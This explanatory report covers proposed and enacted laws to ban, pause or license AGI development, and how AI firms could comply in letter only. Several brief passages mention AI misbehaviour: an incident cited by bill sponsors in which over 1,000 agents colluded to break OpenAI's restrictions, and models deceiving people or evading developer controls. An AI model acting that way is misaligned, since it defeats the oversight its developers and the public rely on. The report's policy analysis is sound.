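# Laws to stop AI developers from building AGI, and how firms could comply in letter only

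## What would it mean to forbid or license the building of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence is substantially better than humans at nearly all of them. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to write laws for the most capable AI models, and some now propose to stop companies from building AGI or superintelligence at all. Whether such a law could work depends partly on how developers make these systems, and partly on whether companies can obey its wording and still do what the legislature wanted to prevent. Companies with good lawyers can often do this, a problem long familiar to tax officials.

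AGI has no settled legal meaning, and researchers disagree about its scientific one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out physical skills and economic value. They note that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting a system as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is a poor measure of generality because it is not general in any meaningful way. A court would need a single definition to decide whether a company had broken the law.

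### How developers make a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers train a network by giving it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this process.

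The first stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The developer then refines the base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People may judge the outputs, or an automatic check may do so where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics. A third technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can require very little data (some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples), but because it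 needs a stronger model, it is better suited to spreading existing abilities than to creating new ones.

Finally, the company puts the model to use, usually with extra software that lets it browse the web, run programs or work towards a goal over many steps. The users may be customers or the company's own staff. Internal use matters for the law because outsiders know least about models that are used only inside the company, and a law that applies only when a company sells or releases a model would not cover them.

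Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled; the speed of a chip corresponds to the speed of the car. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A company running 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that total.

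Legislators favor the amount of computing used to train a model as a measure because a company can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can verify it afterwards. But there is no agreed way to count it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and omit earlier trial runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act counts all the computing used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

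Neither method includes inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses when it answers or acts. A single answer uses very little. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, while one inference took about 3 × 10^11, a trillion times fewer. But a popular model answers so often that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinement after pre-training and from extra computing at the time of use, when a "reasoning system" works through intermediate steps before it answers. A legal limit on pre-training alone would therefore miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

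### Four kinds of legal control

An outright ban forbids a company from ever building the system, starting the day the law takes effect. Because building the system is itself the offence, the company has to know beforehand which projects would produce it. This may be hard, since new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. A developer could break the law by accident, or claim that it had done so by accident. One response is to forbid or monitor precursor capabilities, which are abilities short of AGI that lead towards it, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help.

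A pause is a ban that requires a company to stop, or not start, until a condition is met. Its effect depends mostly on that condition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. Anyone could check fairly easily whether that had happened. A Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) draft of a separate bill quotes an appeal by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Reasonable people could argue for years about whether those conditions had been met. A pause can also apply to something other than the model. The bill that quotes the appeal, the U.S.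 Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards.

Under a licence, a company must apply to a regulator, supply evidence, wait for approval and keep to any conditions attached. The timing matters a great deal, because a licence to release a model leaves the developer free to build it and use it internally, whereas a licence to build is required before training begins. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), though the political mood has since changed. A government power to block dangerous models comes close to a licence, and Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The difference is that if the regulator does nothing, a company that needs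 a licence must wait, while a company that faces only a blocking power may go ahead.

Duties to disclose and test leave a company free to build AGI, but require it to examine its models, publish how it manages their risks and, under some laws, report accidents. These duties apply during development and after release. The leading American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how the state is putting it into practice. While SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described its central requirement as a published document on the developer's risk assessment, mitigation policies and security measures. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around rules of this type. These rules also do the least to stop AGI, since a company could publish an honest account of its risks and carry on building.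 They support a ban or a licence indirectly, by informing regulators about what developers are doing.

### Evasion, avoidance and creative compliance

The Boston Fed's *From Our Bookshelf* (1999) retells an example from the law professor Leo Katz that helps to distinguish the ways of escaping a law. A wealthy shoemaker wants to give his son $1,000 a year and deduct the money from his taxes, but the law does not allow deductions for gifts.

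He could enter the $1,000 in his books as payment for leather he never bought. That is evasion, which means breaking a law and concealing it. He could give up the deduction and lower his tax bill by paying into a pension. That is avoidance, in the sense of lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, and nobody minds, because Parliament or Congress created the pension relief for this use. Or he could take his attorney's advice and give his son $10,000, borrow it back for the business, and pay him $1,000 a year in interest. Interest on a business loan is a business expense, so it is arguably deductible. Every document is true, and the son still gets his $1,000 every year.

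The attorney's plan is creative compliance, which means obeying the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. (Usage varies. HMRC, the British tax authority, calls the pension "tax planning" in its *Avoidance Handling Process* and reserves "avoidance" for contrived schemes like the loan.) The socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet made the idea familiar through research on tax and company accounts. In *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, McBarnet (2001) explains that creative compliance is attractive because the company can always say it has done nothing illegal. Nobody knows whether that is true until a court decides, and often nobody brings the case. If the scheme fails, the company has made a bad legal argument, which carries much less stigma than fraud.

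Most tax avoidance schemes "simply do not work", according to the British government's *Introduction to tax avoidance*, and people who use them may owe penalties on top of the tax. Even a tax office that wins late can still collect the money. A government that wins its case after a developer has finished the forbidden model is in a worse position, especially if the developer has published the weights, since nobody can recall them. Delaying the case could therefore be enough to defeat a law on AGI, even if the developer eventually loses.

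Some scholars call this middle ground avoision. The word is at least as old as the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Tax avoision* (1979), but Katz gave it wider use in his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains*. The Kirkus review of the book quotes his definition: acts "hovering in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion". Katz is more forgiving of such acts than McBarnet. Courts care about how a result came about as well as the result itself, which is why they ask whether the police coerced a confession. As the Boston Fed reviewer reads him, Katz thinks the shoemaker's loan is both legal and ethical. McBarnet is concerned that the policy fails whether or not such acts are legal and ethical.

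*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term "avoision" to the EU's AI Act. It defines avoision as conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. The paper cites an estimate that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has a reason to escape the law's duties to save on compliance, but to stay within the law's wording to avoid a fine.

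### Precise rules and broad standards

How easily a firm can comply in letter only depends on how the legislature writes the prohibition. A precise rule specifies in advance what is forbidden, such as driving above 70 miles an hour. A broad standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves whoever applies it later to decide what is forbidden. For AI, a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would be a rule, and a ban on systems that endanger the public would be a standard.

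Rules that tell companies what the law covers also show them how to avoid it. One of McBarnet's examples concerns British company law in the 1980s, which required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board. So a parent with debts to hide would take half the shares in a company and let its bank take the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes for every one held by the bank's. The parent could therefore win every board vote, but the company met neither test, so its debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

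In 1989 Parliament replaced the tests with something closer to a standard, which depended on whether the parent actually exercised control. The broader wording narrowed the loophole, but companies still got around it with 50-50 joint ventures, arguing that neither partner exercised control.

Standards have their own problems. Companies complain, with some justification, that they cannot know in advance what is legal and that officials have too much discretion. An accounting standard that required firms to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts because critics found it too vague. Firms then asked for guidance, and some treated the detailed examples in it as new rules to work around. Enforcers may also hesitate to use a broad power for fear that a court will narrow it. The British panel that policed company accounts announced that it would override technical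 compliance whenever accounts were not "true and fair", but McBarnet found that ten years after its creation it had never done so. However, uncertainty about where a standard applies can itself make companies careful.

Perhaps no wording of the law avoids both problems. Sandroni and Katz (2023), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, prove that all reasonable legal systems can be manipulated by schemes that involve neither lying nor breaking the law, and that rules against such schemes can have only limited success. Careful drafting is still useful, because a scheme can cost a firm more than obeying the law would.

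Wording is only half of McBarnet's explanation. Creative compliance also takes people with the motive and resources to find ways around the law, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a single AI system is likely to have both. Any proposal to forbid or license AGI therefore has to address whether the law can describe what it forbids and whether it can make firms obey.

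## Which laws and bills could stop a developer today?

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union forbids a company from building AGI or makes it wait for permission before it starts training. The existing laws deal mainly with testing, disclosure and accidents. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures, including a permanent ban on superintelligence, but Congress has passed none of them. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

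### Laws already enacted

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

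Once a model is on the market, Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to restrict its availability or have the company withdraw it. But the Act regulates products, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also exempts a model used only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore train AGI, use it only for its own research and arguably have no obligations under the Act.

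The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest European rules come to forbidding a company to build a dangerous model. However, signing is voluntary (Meta refused), and each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from internal use. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more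 than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

SB 53 gives California no power to halt a training run. It does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty against those that don't. So a company that has promised in its framework to stop development at a certain level of danger would break the law by carrying on. But the company can rewrite that promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

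Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but its duties do not begin until January 1, 2027. They resemble California's, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which would not have restricted training.

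Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September, California Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Outside oversight would make it harder for a developer to misreport its risks but would not by itself give anyone the right to stop the work.

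### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. It is the only current proposal that would permanently ban companies from building a kind of AI, in this case superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would count a system as superintelligence if it outperformed humans at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

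The summary that Sanders and Casar published with their announcement was broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. AGI, by the usual definition, matches human performance without clearly exceeding it, so this earlier wording would have outlawed AGI permanently. The wording that Stan reports seems to outlaw only systems beyond AGI, which would leave AGI subject to the bill's temporary pause and licensing system.

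The pause would start at once and would apply to work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is modest by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Congress could therefore prolong it for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and issuing permissive rules.

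After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before beginning development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter is probably the strongest of these controls over building, because a company could not lawfully begin without one, while final approval comes after the system already exists.

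The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. A ban could cover models already on sale, because researchers have repeatedly found in tests that current models can deceive people. A duty to watch for these abilities would be much easier for companies to accept, and would leave the department with the hard decision of how to respond.

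People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The penalties would also apply to anyone who tries to get around the ban or the pause. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that a company built anyway.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues that the bill would hold companies to their own statements. Meta and OpenAI have said they would stop development if a system outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The bill's sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back this up. They also cite an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents reached the internet,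 exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and they say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

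The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the proposed ban. Responding to the September 3 announcement, ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that a ban would give up these benefits largely on the basis of predictions. It also argues that safety research can proceed alongside development, and that China would not stop, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger.

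The first objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and existing models could presumably keep helping medical researchers, but a threshold of 10^25 operations would delay many new models that nobody would call superintelligent. The two sides disagree about whether safety research can keep pace with development, and ITIF's statement offers little evidence that it can. The objection about China is harder to answer. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would begin before any agreement existed. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged resistance on this point, including from people in the tech industry.

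The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, is closer to the sponsors' position. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president.

### Bills to test, license or block models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three other serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and how early the government can intervene.

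The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version included a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favored the bill. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revised version drops the provision overriding stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

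Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organizations to test models. Because the approval requirement applies to release, the bill would place few limits on internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, limit what goes into developing them, or require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

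Of the three, this bill is the most likely to stop a company from building AGI, because limits on the inputs to development apply before a finished system exists. Maloy, a Republican, also backs it. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but the bill's main weakness is that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time for developers that release several models a year.

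Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older, narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. It would set up an Energy Department testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and bar developers from deploying such systems without taking part. The department would also have to suggest ways for Congress to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalization. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation a year later.

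A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy has also proposed a kill switch bill. Such a power could be valuable when a model is doing damage, but the developer would already have built the model by then.

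Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government have the power to block risky training, which most of these bills don't clearly grant. His plan would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan would slow progress toward AGI and might stop particular training runs, but it assumes that companies will keep building.

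| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main control | Could it stop a company from building a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Testing, risk reduction, withdrawal from the market | No, if the company keeps the model for purely internal use |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports | Only by penalizing a company that breaks its own promise to stop |
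| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; duties begin January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No direct power |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Ban, pause, then charters | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed | Independent testing, power to block | Perhaps; the July version could suspend development |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | Not directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing, limits on development | Yes |
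| S. 2938 | Introduced | Federal testing before deployment | Not directly |
| S. 4214 | Introduced | Halt to new data centers | Only by limiting computing power |

These bills may not pass. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of that week, the bills from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Fortune considered the superintelligence ban unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January, which should help, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described superintelligence as a race that the United States had to win.

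### Lawsuits and existing powers

Without a new statute, anyone who wants to stop a developer has to use a law written for something else. Charity law has had the most effect so far, because OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general can sue to keep a charity's assets devoted to its purpose, so when OpenAI proposed to restructure its business, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

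OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business in May 2025, after talks with the offices of both attorneys general. In October 2025, they allowed a revised version of the plan to go ahead with conditions. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the new company's directors, and its safety committee can order the company to hold back a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow its release. The attorneys general won this power without any AI statute, but it covers only release, and the committee belongs to an organization whose mission is based on the assumption that someone will build AGI. The same approach would not work against Google and Meta because they are ordinary companies.

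Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, has also tried to hold it to its original purpose. His first lawsuit, in February 2024, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology. Musk withdrew the case that June, before any court had ruled on this. He sued again in federal court, and in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. Musk, who has his own AI company, did not ask the court to forbid AGI, and even a complete victory would mainly have affected who controlled OpenAI and its money.

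Tort law, which deals with wrongful harm to others, looks more promising in theory because courts can order a defendant to stop a dangerous activity as well as pay damages. In practice, it is difficult to get such an order in time. The US Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, and experts disagree widely about how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe.

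A 2008 lawsuit over a particle accelerator shows how a court might respond to a suit to stop AGI. Two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The trial court dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed, finding that the men had not shown a credible threat of harm. People who sued over AGI would have better evidence, including warnings from the developers themselves, but they would still be asking a judge to act on a disputed forecast.

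Tort suits against AI companies have so far concerned injuries that had already happened. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, asking for damages and for safeguards such as age checks and parental controls. Suits like this can change how a company designs its products, and a large enough award could make it more cautious, but they do not stop it from training a stronger model.

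Regulators have occasionally used privacy and consumer law to have a model deleted or a service suspended. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. But both agencies objected to how the company had handled personal data, so a developer could satisfy them by using lawful data or changing its practices.

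The Trump administration has also acted without waiting for Congress. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary system for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. If so, this was an unusually direct use of an existing power against a developer, though an export licence only controls where a model goes, so the company can still build it domestically.

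The administration seems to have taken a harder line since then. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also say that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A president can adopt a policy quickly through executive action, but that president or the next can drop it just as quickly.

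Congress could also restrict the buildings that developers need. Sanders introduced S. 4214, the data center moratorium, on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes wording that covers upgrades as well as new construction and keeps the moratorium in place until Congress passes a law expressly ending it. A moratorium is easier to enforce than a ban on AGI because an inspector can check a building site without deciding how intelligent a model is. But the bill has not become law, and it would leave companies free to train new models in the data centers they already have.

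## Can a law say what AGI is?

It is much harder for an inspector to tell whether a company has built AGI than whether it is building a data center, and a court could not begin to decide until the legislature had defined the term. Drafters can define the banned system by the harm it could do, its abilities, the resources that go into it, or the research that leads to it. The choice affects how early in development the law applies and who can check compliance.

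### Four kinds of definition

A law with an outcome definition forbids whatever could lead to some disaster, usually human extinction. Because it targets the disaster people fear, a company can't escape it by switching to a new training method. But nobody can directly measure whether a system could cause that disaster. If the law requires proof that a system can destroy humanity, it takes effect too late. If it covers any system that might, what it bans depends on forecasts, and experts' forecasts differ enormously.

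An outcome definition can also cover the wrong systems. The September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar covered AI that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A program very good at political disinformation might fit that wording even if it were nothing like AGI. And a developer that sincerely believed its AGI was safe would conclude that the law did not apply to it.

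A capability definition lists abilities and takes effect once a system has them, which is usually after training. The developer, a government institute or an outside laboratory would test for them. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence this way. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, the definition concerns systems that can work for long stretches without supervision, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps rewrite themselves to escape human control.

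A definition that requires several traits at once excludes ordinary software, but it also excludes a system that lacks just one of them. In their 2025 paper on defining AGI, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues divided human cognition into ten abilities. They gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, 57% overall but zero for storing long-term memories. If a law defined AGI as human-level performance in all ten, a company could comply by leaving memory out of an otherwise superhuman system. If the law used the average score instead, excellent mathematics could make up for having no memory. Legislators could reduce the problem by also covering systems that someone could easily upgrade to meet the definition, as Sanders and Casar did, but then they have to say what counts as easy.

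An input definition counts resources, usually training compute. It can take effect before training starts, and both the company and an inspector can calculate the total. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A threshold may catch a huge model that only forecasts the weather and miss a capable model trained with little compute, and it will miss more of these as training methods improve. Congress Docket, another guide to S. 2938, notes that the Energy Secretary could replace that bill's compute threshold through a rule, if Congress approves it. That would let the law keep up with the technology, but only as fast as Congress approves the changes.

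Some proposals would limit the number of chips instead. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, proposes that nobody own more than eight of the most advanced chips without international monitoring. A limit that low would be hard for a company to get around, but it would also cover many university laboratories.

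An activity definition forbids a kind of research, such as work intended to produce AGI. It takes effect earliest, possibly years before a dangerous system exists, but investigators would have to read a company's plans, messages and code to work out its researchers' intent. They could easily catch harmless work, because much of the research that brings AGI closer also improves ordinary products. They could also miss a team that did the forbidden research without mentioning AGI. A narrower description would help. For example, the SAFE AI Act's possible limit on fully automated AI research depends on whether people take part in the work, which evaluators inside the company could observe.

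Legislators can combine these definitions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit the scale of training and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Its drafters believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that new development methods could weaken it. A ban on research would slow the development of such methods, keeping the limit on compute useful for longer.

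### Does the definition have to be precise?

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, thinks much of the campaign for an AGI ban relies on the wrong kind of definition. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), Hernandez argues that a ban on whatever could cause extinction would apply too late, because a court could establish that a system fits the description only after everyone was dead. Hernandez argues that the law should instead forbid specific precursors and hold companies liable for crossing the line whether or not they meant to. European regulators can already fine a company for poor data security before anyone steals the data, and the US government can penalize a company for exporting restricted software without a licence, even by mistake.

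One reader objected that most serious proposals already use limits on compute or chips. Hernandez accepted that the original claim was probably too broad and applied more to campaigners' language than to draft laws. Hernandez still does not want to rely on compute limits, because companies are expected to work around them, and would prefer thresholds for dangerous abilities. The post's examples are replicating without human help, acquiring resources at scale and systematically deceiving people.

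These thresholds are modeled on nuclear arms control. Nuclear rules refer to 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, test explosions of any size, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Hernandez points out that treaties do not forbid "weapons that might end humanity".

These numbers are real, but most of them do not mark where a ban begins. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the figures for plutonium and uranium to plan its inspections, because they are roughly the amounts from which someone could make a bomb. Countries may own much more if they accept the safeguards that apply to them. The missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement, and the treaty against all test explosions has never entered into force. The nuclear example therefore supports precise thresholds for inspection better than for prohibition.

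Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but, as another reader of the post observed, nobody knows the critical mass for AGI. Hernandez's examples would also need numerical limits. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, how often and in what circumstances a model must deceive people before the deception is systematic. Because the examples are capability thresholds, they would take effect before a catastrophe but usually after the developer had trained the model.

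Hernandez was partly answering TsviBT, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, who had asked whether a fuzzy definition of AGI is a problem, since the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. To convict someone of murder, a jury has to decide what the killer intended, and perhaps whether the killer reasonably feared for their own life. A jury could presumably also decide whether a company was trying to build AGI. And a fuzzy ban might deter people without many trials, since most researchers want to publish their work and don't want to be criminals.

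Hernandez gives two reasons why AGI is different. First, society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, tragic as that is, but it might not survive a mistake about AGI. Second, the penalties would probably be weaker. The risk of prison keeps people well away from anything that might count as murder, but Hernandez expects an AGI ban to follow the EU's AI Act. The Act bans selling or using systems for practices such as social scoring, but not developing them, and it punishes violations mainly with fines, which a company can treat as a business expense. Hernandez estimates that multinationals get away with perhaps 80% of the tax avoidance they attempt, and argues that this much avoidance would be unacceptable under an AGI ban.

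The 80% figure is only a lawyer's impression, but the point about the consequences of a mistake seems right. The point about penalties is weaker now than when Hernandez made it, because the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover development as well as deployment, and offenders could go to prison. However, criminal penalties create a different problem, since American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal statute that is too vague.

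A lawyer in Tokyo gave Hernandez a counterexample. The lawyer said Japan's tax authority deliberately leaves some of its boundaries ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to company lawyers' questions and generally abides by them, but not when a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer thought an AI regulator could work the same way. Hernandez doubted this would succeed in Europe without strict liability, and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The approach also depends on a professional agency that companies trust, and a new AI department would take years to become one.

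A precise definition can also fail. Another reader cited the American ban on assault weapons, which carefully listed features that had little to do with how deadly a gun was.

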